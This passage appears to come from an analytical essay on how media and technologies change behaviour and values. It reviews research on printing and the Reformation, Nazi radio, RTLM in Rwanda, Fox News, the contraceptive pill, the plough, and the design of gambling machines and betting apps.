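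*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) studies how printers used their presses. Many cities had either a single printer or a few who had agreed not to compete. In a summary for LSE, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25 percent when another firm entered, and that printers then looked for something different to sell. Cities with several competing printers just before 1517 went on to print more Protestant works. They were also more likely to pass Reformation laws, which committed them to public education and welfare.

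A city that was already restless might have attracted both printers and reformers. *Media, markets and institutional change* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015) addresses this problem by using the deaths of printers shortly before the Reformation. A death often broke up a cartel and let new firms in, and its timing had nothing to do with local religious opinion. In the study, competition among printers made the most difference where city governments had the least autonomy from feudal lords.

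Their estimates have limits too. *New Media and Market Structure*, a preliminary draft by Dittmar and Seabold (2017), associates an extra printing firm with about 134 more Protestant publications but also 56 more Catholic ones. The link from Protestant printing to Reformation laws was no longer statistically clear when they compared only cities in the same region, partly because too few printers had died to allow such close comparisons. The Reformation also transformed the book trade, as Pettegree describes in *Print and the Reformation*, which is why both research projects measured printing before 1517.

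Together, the two studies make it likely that print helped the Reformation to establish itself, but they do not show how much it helped or how many people changed their beliefs. Both measure a city's official religion or laws, which a council or prince often decided. Some councillors wanted the Church's property, and others gave way to pressure from preachers and crowds. A newly Protestant city must have contained many people who conformed without changing their beliefs.

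### German radio under two governments

German radio changed its political content twice in less than four years, so researchers can separate the effect of that content from the effect of having radio at all. Until 1929 the stations broadcast concerts, lectures and sport, and regulations kept politics off the air. That year the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, began using radio against a nationalist referendum on war reparations, and pro-government political broadcasts increased from then on. The Nazis had almost no airtime until Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, when they took over the stations. Hitler, who had never had access to radio before, spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

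In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) calculated radio signal strength in 958 districts and followed them through five parliamentary elections. The Nazi vote grew more slowly in places with a good signal while radio supported the republic, but faster in those places in March 1933.

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent. They also estimate that without radio in early 1933, the party would have won 41.0 percent that March instead of 43.9 percent. That 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932. This is a large effect for a five-week campaign, especially one aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

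The reversal makes the study convincing. Districts with good reception were more urban and better off, but a lasting difference like that cannot easily explain why radio reduced the Nazi vote in one election and raised it in another. The main worry is that other things changed along with the broadcasts. In early 1933 the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democrats' meetings. If they did more of this in places with good reception, the estimate for March 1933 includes some of the effect of this repression.

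Radio also did little to protect the Weimar Republic. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932, while radio stations were almost entirely opposed to the party. The Depression evidently influenced voters far more than radio did.

Because elections no longer measured opinion after 1933, Adena and colleagues counted the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the Jews deported before 1942, mostly after ordinary Germans had denounced them. On average, both numbers were higher in cities with better radio reception. The effect was strongest where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350 or had voted for extreme nationalists in 1924. Where a sizeable Jewish community had lived without such hostility, better reception went with fewer letters and deportations.

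Adena and colleagues use this result to separate persuasion from coordination. If the broadcasts had only signalled that nobody would punish attacks on Jews, they might have had no effect in tolerant cities, but they should not have reduced hostility there. So at least part of the effect must have come from changing people's minds, in one direction or the other. The argument is good but not conclusive, because coordination could also have reduced hostility. In a city where people knew that their neighbours disliked the Nazis, a vicious broadcast might have alerted them all at once that Jews needed protection, and helped them to cooperate in hiding people.

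Even if listeners changed their minds, they may have changed their beliefs about the regime rather than their values. Someone who already thought persecution was wrong might have learned from the radio how far the Nazis meant to go. In the hostile cities, the broadcasts could build on existing prejudices. This is weak evidence that propaganda can give a population new values, but better evidence that the same message can push people with different values further apart.

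### RTLM and the Rwandan genocide

Hutu extremists seized power in Rwanda in April 1994 after the president's plane was shot down. Over the next three months, militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a radio station founded by members of the extremist movement, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and described killing them as self-defence. It also made clear that the new government would not punish the killers.

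RTLM had a strong transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weak one in the capital. Its founders probably chose sites where they expected a sympathetic audience, so villages near a transmitter may have been more prone to violence anyway. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, avoided this problem by using the terrain. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area, and allowed for each village's altitude, its hilliness and its distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mainly on whether a hill happened to stand in the way. He then estimated

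log(h) = β × r + controls + commune effect + error

where h is the number of people in the village whom local courts later prosecuted for violence in the genocide, and r is the share of the village with RTLM reception.

Prosecutions were 12 to 13 percent higher in villages with one standard deviation more coverage by the station that called for genocide. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference, so radio itself was not the cause. The effect seemed stronger where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a smaller minority.

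RTLM reception in a village was also associated with more militia violence in neighbouring villages. Including these spillovers, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to RTLM, or 10 percent of everyone prosecuted. About 22,000 of them belonged to militias or other organised groups, more than a quarter of the 77,000 people prosecuted for organised violence. Spillovers accounted for 16,000 of those 22,000. The other 29,000 perpetrators were ordinary civilians, about 7 percent of the 432,000 civilians prosecuted. He found no spillovers among civilians.

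This pattern is consistent with coordination, because a man deciding whether to join a militia cares how many others will join, and the militias recruited across village boundaries. But spillovers would also occur if listeners repeated what they had heard, and Yanagizawa-Drott does not claim to distinguish the two explanations.

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical view by interviewing perpetrators in prison. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he rejected the common belief that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. Most of the men said that local leaders, or groups who came to find them, had recruited them in person. Few gave radio as their reason, even though blaming it would have made them look less responsible. However, they may not have known whether their recruiters had been listening to RTLM. Straus thought that the station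 had "catalyzed some key actors, coordinated elites, and bolstered local messages of violence".

Gordon Danning raised a different objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). Yanagizawa-Drott knew where RTLM could be received but had no data on who listened, and only about a third of households in the areas he studied owned a radio. If few people in a village listened, either each listener had a very large effect or the villages with reception differed in some other way. For example, a hill that blocks a signal might also slow a militia on foot.

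Danning's objection has partial answers. People can listen together and repeat what they hear, and one militia leader with a radio may be enough to mobilise a village. Villages with better reception also looked similar to others in population density and distance from roads and towns. But without data on listening, it is difficult to check whether single listeners mobilised whole villages, so the objection still has force.

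RTLM probably increased the killing, and the results for militias suggest that it did so partly by helping organisers. The figure of 51,000 is much less certain, because it extrapolates from differences between nearby villages to the whole country and treats prosecutions as a count of killers. Even if the figure is right, 90 percent of participation had other causes, so Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they first appear to.

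None of this shows that listeners came to hate Tutsis more. Militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so some men may have joined out of fear. Others wanted loot, and one perpetrator told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that killing paid better than growing crops. In terms of the rule above, RTLM may have worked mainly by raising n and lowering c. Paluck's later experiment with radio drama in Rwanda also changed perceived norms much more than personal beliefs.

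### Fox News and American elections

Fox News, a conservative cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. By the November 2000 election, it was available on cable in about 20 percent of American towns. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan argued in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that, among otherwise similar towns, chance largely determined which ones had the channel by then. They compared voting in 9,256 towns and found that between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in those without it.

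They estimated that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers who did not already vote Republican to do so. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear who counts as a viewer. For the same number of extra votes, an audience a quarter of the size means a persuasion rate four times as high.

DellaVigna and Kaplan measured the audience in two ways. The persuasion rate was 3 to 8 percent when they counted everyone who recalled watching recently, and 11 to 28 percent when they used viewing diaries, which recorded a much smaller audience. The lower figures are averages over a large group that includes many casual viewers, while the higher ones are based on the assumption that regular viewers account for the whole effect. Jun and Lee used the same study's data to get their much wider range.

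DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News also affected turnout, so some of the new Republican votes may have come from Republicans who would otherwise have stayed at home, rather than from former Democrats. In *The Consequences of Broader Media Choice*, Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Ladd (2014) used a survey of 22,595 people during the 2000 campaign to examine which voters Fox News influenced. As in Germany, the effect depended on what people already thought. Access to Fox News made Republicans and independents more likely to support the Republican candidate, but had no clear effect on Democrats.

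In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu studied the influence of Fox News over a longer period. They relied on the fact that people watch a channel more when it has a low number on their cable system, because they come across it sooner. Cable companies assigned these numbers for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local politics. An extra two and a half minutes of Fox News a week, caused by a lower channel number, raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points.

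Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which voters choose what to watch and shift their ideology towards what they see. In the model, removing Fox News would have cut the Republican vote by about half a percentage point in 2000 and by more than 6 points in 2008. The 2008 estimate should be treated with caution because channel numbers can be used to estimate how a few extra minutes affect people who are easily diverted to another channel, but most of the viewing comes from people who seek Fox News out. The model also assumes that votes change because ideology changes, so it cannot test whether that is true.

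Elliott Ash and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *From Viewers to Voters*, which also uses channel numbers and covers elections from 2000 to 2020. A one-standard-deviation improvement in Fox News's channel position raised the Republican vote share by at least half a percentage point in recent elections for president, Congress and state governor. The effect grew from 2004 to 2016 and then levelled off. In surveys, people in places where Fox News had a better position described themselves as more conservative and were more likely to identify as Republicans.

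This is the best evidence among these cases that a partisan medium changed more than votes. Party identity usually lasts longer than a preference for one candidate, and it influences how people judge later events. But party identity is partly about belonging to a group. A viewer could start calling himself a Republican because people like him do, or because he has new beliefs about what Democrats intend, and still judge right and wrong by the same standards. A change in ideology is closer to a change in values, though people can also call themselves conservative for social reasons.

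Research on the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009, suggests that Fox News coordinated people as well as persuading them. Vanessa Williamson, Theda Skocpol and John Coggin found in *The Tea Party and the Remaking of Republican Conservatism* (2011) that Fox News publicised the movement's rallies in advance, while CNN mostly covered them as they happened. The advance publicity let sympathisers know where to go and that others would be there, and it gave scattered local groups something like a national organisation.

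*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag, Stan Veuger and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first large coordinated Tea Party rallies, with places where it stayed dry. More protesters turned out in the dry places, and afterwards the movement was stronger there, more people supported its positions, and Republicans won more votes in 2010. The extra votes far outnumbered the extra protesters. Since rain on one day does not directly change anybody's politics, the rallies themselves must have influenced people, including many who stayed at home. Gathering people who already agree can therefore change the views of others. The study does not measure how much of the turnout was due to Fox News.

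### Conduct, values and persistence

All four cases include good evidence that behaviour changed, though the evidence is better for the direction of the change than for its size. Voting in Germany and the United States shifted with the content of broadcasts. Printing presses probably made cities more likely to adopt Protestantism, and the radio station RTLM probably increased participation in the Rwandan genocide.

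Only the research on Fox News used surveys of people's political outlook, and it found a shift in ideology and party identity. The German letters and denunciations suggest that propaganda strengthened some people's hostility and weakened others', but they record how people acted under a dictatorship, not necessarily what they believed. The main studies of the Reformation and Rwanda did not measure individual values.

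The German case is the clearest evidence on whether such changes last. Five weeks of Nazi broadcasting reversed the electoral effect of more than three years of radio that favoured the republic, so the earlier broadcasts cannot have created firm convictions in many listeners. In Rwanda the killing ended because a rebel army won the war, so its end is not evidence of what listeners still believed. Fox News is still on the air, so it is not yet possible to observe whether its effects would outlast it. The advantage of having an early press shrank during the sixteenth century as printing spread and politics became the main factor, yet Protestantism has lasted for 500 years. By the time that advantage shrank, Protestantism had its own churches and schools, so children grew up with it whether or not they read pamphlets.

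A message could have a large effect without reaching everyone directly. Only a third of German households had a radio in 1934, about the same share as in Rwanda, and few Germans of Luther's time could read. Group listening, reading aloud and recruitment by neighbours extended the reach of both radio and print. Fox News had a small effect on the average voter, but half a percentage point can decide a close national election.

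In every case, someone intended the direction of change, though often not everyone involved did. Luther wanted to reform the Church, while the printers who spread his ideas were mostly trying to make a living. The Nazis and the founders of RTLM wanted to instil hatred and obedience, but Nazi propaganda had the opposite effect in some German cities. Fox News had commercial reasons for appealing to conservatives, but Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that it would have attracted more viewers by being more moderate, which suggests that ratings were not its only goal.

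## The contraceptive pill and other technologies that changed the cost of an act

Unlike soap operas, pamphlets and news channels, the contraceptive pill carries no message, yet many people credit it with one of the largest moral changes of the twentieth century, the acceptance of sex outside marriage. The usual explanation is that a device makes an act safer or easier, more people do it, and the norm against it then weakens. The norm may weaken because it no longer prevents much harm, or because many of the people who used to enforce it now do the act themselves.

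The first two steps can happen without the third. If a bridge toll falls, more people will cross the bridge without changing their ideas of right and wrong.

### What the pill changed for unmarried women

The United States approved the pill in 1960. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, report that about 3 percent of women on the pill became pregnant in a year of typical use, compared with 12 percent of those using condoms and 20 percent of those using diaphragms. By 1965, 41 percent of married women under 30 who used contraception took the pill. Most unmarried women under 21 could not get it without their parents' consent. Some told a doctor they were engaged, because doctors routinely prescribed the pill a month or two before a wedding.

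Goldin and Katz use a simple model to explain why the pill mattered for more than sex. A woman can marry now, or train for a profession and marry later. Her career would add an amount a to the household, but each partner loses λ by waiting, partly because they go without sex. The couple waits if a is greater than λ. Suppose the pill lowers λ from 5 to 3. A woman whose a is 4 would have married early before the pill, but now she goes to law school first. Her tastes have not changed, so Stigler and Becker could accept this account.

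Her decision also affects other people. As more couples wait, more good partners are still single at 25, so waiting becomes less risky even for women who never take the pill. But a woman whose *a* is 2 is worse off, because she still marries early and now competes for husbands with women whose careers have made them more attractive as partners.

### The dispute over state laws

To test whether the pill delayed marriage, Goldin and Katz compared states that gave young women access at different times. In 1969 an unmarried woman of 18 could legally get the pill without her parents' consent in nine states, and by 1971 she could do so in 30. Most of these changes had little to do with contraception. The army could draft men for Vietnam at 18, but they could not vote until 21. When states responded by lowering the age of majority, young women gained the right to consent to their own medical treatment.

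The laws did affect who took the pill. In a 1971 survey, 17- to 19-year-olds who had never married were about 4 percentage points more likely to have used it if they lived in a permissive state, when the average was about 11 percent. For marriage, Goldin and Katz estimated

M(i, s, y) = β × P(s, y) + γ × A(s, y) + a(s) + d(y) + controls + error

M is 1 if woman i, a college graduate born in state s and year y, married before she was 23. P is 1 if the state let minors obtain the pill when she was 18, and A is 1 if abortion was legal there then. As in the Brazilian study, a(s) removes permanent differences between places and d(y) removes national changes over time. Access to the pill reduced the share marrying before 23 by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 41 percent. The share fell by about 20 points between women born in 1950 and those born in 1957, so even on this estimate most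 of the fall had other causes.

Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, applied the same idea to births and jobs. Among women who became mothers, those with access to the pill before 21 were 14 percent less likely to have had their first child before 22. Women with early access were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force in their late twenties. Births before 19 did not change, as we would expect if access caused the delay, because most of the laws gave access only from 18. By ages 36 to 44, women with early access had about as many children as women without it, so access seems to have changed when women had children rather than how many they wanted.

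Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, challenged both studies. The laws were confusing, and four teams of researchers had disagreed about when young women gained access to the pill in 35 states. Many states had also let minors consent to abortion at about the same time, so researchers could easily mistake the effect of abortion for the effect of the pill. Myers used statutes, court rulings and newspaper reports to revise the dates for 27 states in Goldin and Katz's list. With the new dates, the 2-point effect on marriage that Goldin and Katz had found shrank to 0.01 points.

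Abortion had much larger effects. Myers estimated that legalising it reduced the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 percentage points, or by 5.0 points where minors could consent to it themselves. Without legal abortion or the pill, the share would have been about 16 percent. Shotgun marriages (those followed by a birth within eight months) fell by about as much as early marriages overall, so abortion seems to have delayed marriage mainly among women who would otherwise have married because they were pregnant. *The Power of Abortion Policy* (Myers 2017) reached the same conclusion. According to a 2017 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, which quotes the published article, easy access to legal abortion cut first births before 19 by 34 percent and shotgun marriages by 63 percent.

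Bailey had meanwhile found errors in her own data. Myers reports that the revised estimate is a fall in early births of at most one or two percentage points, rather than seven. In *Erratum/Addendum*, Bailey still maintains that the pill allowed women to delay motherhood. But the effect on employment was supposed to come from later births, so the correction makes it harder to explain. In *The Opt-In Revolution?*, Bailey, Hershbein and Miller (2012) attribute 8 percent higher hourly wages by age fifty, and 30 percent of the narrowing of the gender pay gap in the 1990s, to early access to the pill. They use the same kind of comparison, so their result also depends on separating the effect of the pill from that of abortion.

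The pill was reliable but had little effect on teenage births. Myers uses a rough calculation to show how a rise in teenage sex could have offset the lower risk of pregnancy. Of women born in 1945, 31 percent had sex before 18, and given the contraception they used, about 63 percent of those would become pregnant within a year, or 20 percent of all women born that year. Of women born in 1955, 47 percent had sex before 18, but better contraception reduced their risk to 49 percent, which makes 23 percent of all women born that year.

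Myers makes the stronger case about early marriage and motherhood, though the pill probably had some effect. In 1971, 42 percent of legal abortions were for women from another state, which makes it harder to compare the effects of state laws. When Myers left out most states from which women could easily travel for an abortion, access to the pill reduced births before 19 by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for access to abortion. These results concern young, unmarried women, and the pill may have mattered more to married couples.

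### From more sex to less shame

Myers agrees with the popular view on one point, that the pill helped cause the sexual revolution. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on births. The public version of the survey that asked women when they first had sex did not include which state they lived in, so Myers could compare only the timing of national trends. Between women born in 1950 and those born in 1955, the share who had sex before 18 rose by 12 percentage points, and so did the share who had used family planning services by that age.

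The timing fits, but the same survey shows that women became only slightly more likely to use contraception the first time they had sex. Among women who first had sex before 21 and outside marriage, 31 percent of those born in 1945 used some contraception, compared with 34 percent of those born in 1955. Pill use had risen, but partly by replacing condoms, so most of these women were taking about the same risk as before, at least at first. Myers mentions a suggestion by George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz that could explain this: once the pill existed, women came under more pressure to have sex whether they took it or not. That would mean the norm changed faster than the risk, because a boyfriend who assumed that everyone was on the pill would no longer accept pregnancy as a reason to wait.

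Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner modelled the third step, from conduct to norms, in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (2014). In their model, parents put time and effort into teaching their daughters to be ashamed of premarital sex, because a birth outside marriage would damage the daughters' prospects. As contraception improves, this teaching prevents less harm, so parents do less of it. Churches and governments also have less reason to stigmatise sex. A simplified version of the parents' decision is to teach shame if

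d × π × L > k

where d is how much the teaching lowers the chance that the daughter has sex, π is the chance that sex leads to pregnancy, L is the harm a pregnancy would do, and k is the cost of the teaching. Suppose that d = 0.4, L = 100 and k = 10. If π is 0.6, the teaching prevents 24 units of harm and is worth the effort. If contraception lowers π to 0.1, it prevents only 4, and sensible parents stop. Their daughter grows up with less shame than her mother had, so her preferences really are different, although her parents were only responding to costs.

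The model is plausible, and it explains why a norm might take a generation to fade. But many parents thought premarital sex was a sin and would have objected to it even if pregnancy were impossible. The model also cannot directly explain why people came to accept homosexuality, since gay sex never carried a risk of pregnancy. *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a different route. Some people had traditionally argued that sex was legitimate only if it could produce children. Once heterosexual couples were openly having sex for pleasure, it became difficult to use this argument against anyone else. In this account, people are trying to make their moral judgements consistent, which is closer to a change in values than to a response to a lower risk of pregnancy.

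Surveys show that stated attitudes changed. Hopster and colleagues cite research by Jean Twenge, Ryne Sherman and Brooke Wells, which found that the share of Americans who said premarital sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 55 percent by the 2010s. These figures are weak evidence about the cause, because they begin a decade after the pill was approved and there is no comparison group of Americans who lived without it. Acceptance of premarital sex also kept rising for decades after most single women could get the pill. That could be the slow effect of parents teaching less shame, but it could equally come from growing individualism, less religion or more women in paid work. An earlier sexual revolution took place in the 1920s, before the pill, although scholars partly credit contraception for that one too.

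### Pistols, pork and ploughs

Hopster and colleagues compare the pill with three other technologies and describe five ways in which technology can contribute to moral change. It can make new acts possible, as the pill did for sex with little risk of pregnancy. It can change the costs and rewards, including moral ones, of acts that were already possible. For example, someone who dislikes factory farming but loves bacon might give up pork if lab-grown meat tasted as good. It can also destabilise an established norm, create conditions in which some norms survive better than others, or give people a tool for promoting or resisting a moral cause. For instance, animal activists use hidden cameras to expose conditions on farms, and farms use cameras to keep activists out.

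Hopster and colleagues' example of a destabilised norm is duelling in Britain. Aristocrats learned to fence when young, so few other people could take part while duels were fought with swords. During the eighteenth century pistols replaced swords, and a merchant could fire a pistol as well as a lord. They suggest that duelling then lost its prestige because it no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Duels had also become less deadly, since early pistols were inaccurate and there was more time for tempers to cool. If making an act easier and safer always weakened the norm against it, duelling should have become more acceptable. Instead it disappeared. But the historian Robert Shoemaker, who supplied much of the evidence, rejects their explanation. He found that the vast majority of London duellists were still gentlemen, and he thinks duelling declined because ideas of honour became gentler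 and men could defend their reputations in court or in the newspapers.

The five patterns are a useful list of ways technology might change morals. They cannot be used to estimate how often it does, because Hopster and colleagues chose cases in which technology seemed to have contributed to the change.

The plough is the case with the best statistical evidence. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Men and women can share farm work fairly evenly when they use hoes and digging sticks. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after small children, so in societies that adopted the plough, men worked in the fields and women worked at home.

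According to Hopster and colleagues' summary, people today whose ancestors used ploughs have less equal ideas about men and women. Fewer women in these societies have paid jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The pattern remains after allowing for income, religion, family structure and inheritance rules. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn also used how well the land suited plough crops as an instrument, much as Rubin used distance from Mainz. The effects are small, and land that suits the plough may have influenced societies in other ways, but the pattern holds up under many checks.

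They also examined the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Even among people born and raised in the same country, those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal beliefs about gender. This comes close to separating the effect of values from that of incentives, because these children face the same laws and job market as their neighbours, and very few will ever use a plough.

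The plough therefore complicates the idea that norms change with the practical consequences of an act. It may have created a norm by making one division of labour more efficient, but the norm survived after most people had stopped farming. Hopster and colleagues attribute its survival to the institutions that grew up around it. Men who controlled the harvest could also gain political power, and plough societies tended to adopt dowries, which made daughters expensive and sons more welcome. Perhaps the norm against premarital sex gave way much faster because it restricted young people, who had reason to drop it once the danger passed, whereas the norms of plough societies gave men advantages that they had reason to defend.

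### New habits and new values

In an older theory in the philosophy of technology, Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink hold that people mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a new technology disturbs these routines, people argue and may settle into new ones. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) objects that this does not explain why only some technologies cause bitter arguments. People can change their routines calmly, as when they move from the country to the city. A technology that nobody has used yet, such as a chip for choosing a child's characteristics, can also deeply disturb them.

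Nickel and colleagues argue that a change is disruptive when it creates moral uncertainty, meaning that people no longer know which values apply to a situation or how to apply them. For example, a mother in 1970 who finds contraceptive pills in her daughter's room may wonder whether this is a betrayal, a sensible precaution or none of her business. When a whole society publicly debates such questions, Nickel and colleagues call it moral inquiry. They look for signs of uncertainty in interviews, oral histories and newspapers.

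They also separate general values, such as privacy, from principles, such as a right to contraception, and from judgements about particular cases. This distinction helps in interpreting the surveys on premarital sex. A woman who used to condemn sex before marriage because it could leave a child without a father may approve of it now that the risk is small. Her judgement has changed, but she cares about children just as much. Another woman may approve because she has come to believe that what two adults do in private is nobody else's concern, which is a change in her values. Both would tell an interviewer that premarital sex is "not wrong at all", so that answer alone doesn't show whether a person's values have changed.

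Uncertainty doesn't prove that values have changed, since people may be confused for a while and then return to their old views. Values can also change without open disagreement, fading slowly as older people die. But if people had to argue about what chastity was for, the pill had done more than reduce the risk of pregnancy.

### Law, movements and markets

The pill itself may have caused little of the change attributed to it. It was on sale for most of the 1960s, but the law and local custom kept it from many of the women whose lives it is supposed to have transformed. In 1966, only 12 of the colleges that answered a survey would prescribe it to unmarried students. The studies of the pill's effects measure the effects of laws about who could have it, rather than those of the pill itself.

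Myers's results strengthen this objection, because the largest effects on early marriage and motherhood came from legalizing abortion, which was not a new invention.

Social movements for sexual and reproductive freedom also came before the pill and were partly a cause of it. Margaret Sanger had campaigned for birth control since the 1910s, and in the 1950s she and the heiress Katherine McCormick helped to pay for the research that produced the pill. The women's movement and laws against discrimination could also explain why women entered the professions, though Goldin and Katz point out that medical schools took more women mainly because more women applied, not because the schools admitted a larger share of those who did.

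American women's employment had been rising, and birth rates had been swinging up and down, long before the pill was approved in 1960. Bailey quotes Gary Becker's view that the pill was "probably not" a major cause of the sharp fall in fertility. If women's wages were rising anyway, couples had reason to want fewer children and would have found some way to limit births, as they had in the past.

Comparisons between states address part of this objection, because a feminist book sold nationwide cannot explain why marriages fell first in the states that changed their laws first. But these comparisons, like those between regions with and without television, miss any effect that the states share. Attitudes to sex spread across state borders through magazines, films and universities, so the comparisons are probably least able to detect the pill's influence on norms.

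Still, law and technology reinforce each other. A law that lets an 18-year-old consent to contraception matters more if a reliable contraceptive exists, and it also makes the pill matter more by helping her get it. Hopster and colleagues call contraception an "enabling technology", without which sex for its own sake would have been difficult to accept. That description is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying the pill caused the sexual revolution, and nobody has measured how much the pill contributed.

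### Conduct, values, persistence, reach and intention

Young women began to have sex earlier, marry later and enter the professions in much larger numbers. The best evidence suggests that abortion contributed more than the pill to later marriage and motherhood. The pill probably contributed to the change in sexual behaviour, but this has not been proven.

Stated values changed too, about family size as well as sex. Goldin and Katz report that 80 percent of non-Catholic women at college wanted at least three children in 1963, and only 29 percent did by 1973. These answers partly reflect what the women expected to give up for a family, so they don't measure preference alone.

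The pill has remained available, so we can't tell whether the new attitudes would survive without it. The plough is better evidence that a norm can outlast the conditions that produced it by generations.

Few technologies have reached as many people as quickly as the contraceptive pill. About 85 percent of American women born in 1948 took it at some point. It could also affect women who never used it, by changing the marriage market and what men expected.

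Sanger and McCormick wanted women to control their own fertility, and in that sense the pill did what they intended. The legislators who lowered the age of majority were mostly thinking about soldiers. The first farmers to use a plough presumably wanted more food and did not consider how it might affect who sat in parliament thousands of years later.

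## Gambling machines and betting apps

Gambling companies earn more from every extra bet, so they have good reason to design products that people find hard to stop using. Makers of the contraceptive pill have no similar reason, because users need only one a day. Gambling products designed this way can change behaviour a great deal, but it is harder to tell whether they change what people want, because many heavy gamblers wish they gambled less.

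### How a slot machine keeps people playing

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing players and designers of gambling machines in Las Vegas. Many of the regular players in her book *Addiction by Design* (2012) had stopped playing to win and played instead to stay in "the zone", a trance-like state in which time, money and other people stopped mattering. A jackpot could annoy them because it interrupted the rhythm. The designers also wanted to keep them playing, a goal the industry calls "time on device".

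Speed makes this time expensive. A player's expected loss per hour is

L = s × n × (1 − r)

where s is the stake, n is the number of bets per hour and r is the share of stakes that the game pays back on average. Suppose that two games both take stakes of 1.00 and pay back 90 percent. A roulette wheel that spins 40 times an hour costs the player 4.00, while a machine that spins 600 times an hour costs 60.00.

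The machine also pays out unpredictably, on what psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. A reward comes after a certain number of attempts on average, but nobody can tell which attempt will bring it. Animals fed this way respond quickly and keep responding long after the food stops. Because any attempt might win, a single loss gives a gambler no clear signal to leave.

Near-misses are losses that look almost like wins, such as two jackpot symbols on the line and a third just above it. Designers can make them common. In many machines, a computer picks a number and stops the reel at the position assigned to that number. Suppose one number out of 64 stops the reel on the jackpot symbol, while six numbers each are assigned to the blank spaces just above and below it. The symbol will stop next to the line 12 times as often as on it, compared with only twice as often on an ordinary reel.

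In 2009, Luke Clark and colleagues tested near-misses with a simplified slot machine and a brain scanner. Participants found near-misses less pleasant than other losses but wanted to play more after them, at least when they had picked the symbol themselves. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, cites a study of casino roulette in which near-misses increased later betting. But in 2020, Jeffrey Pisklak, Joshua Yong and Marcia Spetch reviewed decades of research, ran new experiments with pigeons and people, and found little evidence that near-misses prolong play. Near-misses probably matter less than is commonly believed.

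The evidence is better on losses presented as wins. A modern machine lets the player bet on many lines at once, so a spin often wins on one line and loses on the rest. A player who stakes 1.00 and gets 0.30 back has lost 0.70, but the machine still plays a celebratory sound. If 10 of 100 spins pay more than the stake, 20 pay back 0.30 and 70 pay nothing, the machine plays the sound 30 times, although the player makes money on only 10 spins.

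Mike Dixon and colleagues measured how much players sweated after each kind of spin (2010). Small losses with winning sounds aroused novices about as much as real wins did. In a later experiment (2015), most players remembered such spins as wins, but when the machine played a negative sound instead, most recognised them as losses. A change of sound should not undo a new taste for gambling, so the winning sounds seem to work partly by misleading players about their results. These experiments were short and used small stakes, so they cannot show that any one feature causes addiction.

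The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling (2024) estimated that about 16 percent of adults who use online casino or slot games may have a gambling disorder, compared with about 9 percent of those who bet on sports. The gap fits the idea that faster games do more harm. It could also arise because people who already have a disorder look for the fastest games, and many of them use several products.

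### A sportsbook in every pocket

Sports betting used to be slow, since someone who backed a team in the morning had to wait until the final whistle to learn the result. Most of the United States also had no legal way to do it, because a 1992 federal law effectively confined sports betting to Nevada and a few exceptions. The Supreme Court struck down this law in May 2018, ruling in *Murphy v. NCAA* that it infringed the rights of the states. At least 38 states now allow some form of sports betting, and more than 30 allow it on a phone. Americans bet more than $150 billion in 2024, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens' Personal Financial Health Suffered*, and more than 95 percent of the money bet since the ruling has gone through online channels.

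People who bet by phone don't have to travel to a casino, so going home no longer ends a session. With a linked bank account, they are no longer limited to the cash in their wallet. In-play betting, which lets people bet on the next play rather than the final score, cuts the wait for a result from hours to seconds, so a football match can work much like a slot machine. The company can also prompt a lapsed customer to bet again by sending a notification with an offer at half-time.

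If easy access matters, betting apps should have larger effects than betting counters in casinos. Research described in the textbook chapter found this pattern in calls to the national problem gambling helpline, which rose by about 23 percent where online betting became legal but hardly changed where only in-person betting did. Some of the extra calls may come from people who learned about the helpline from the apps' advertisements, which are widespread and carry its number.

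### What happened to people's debts

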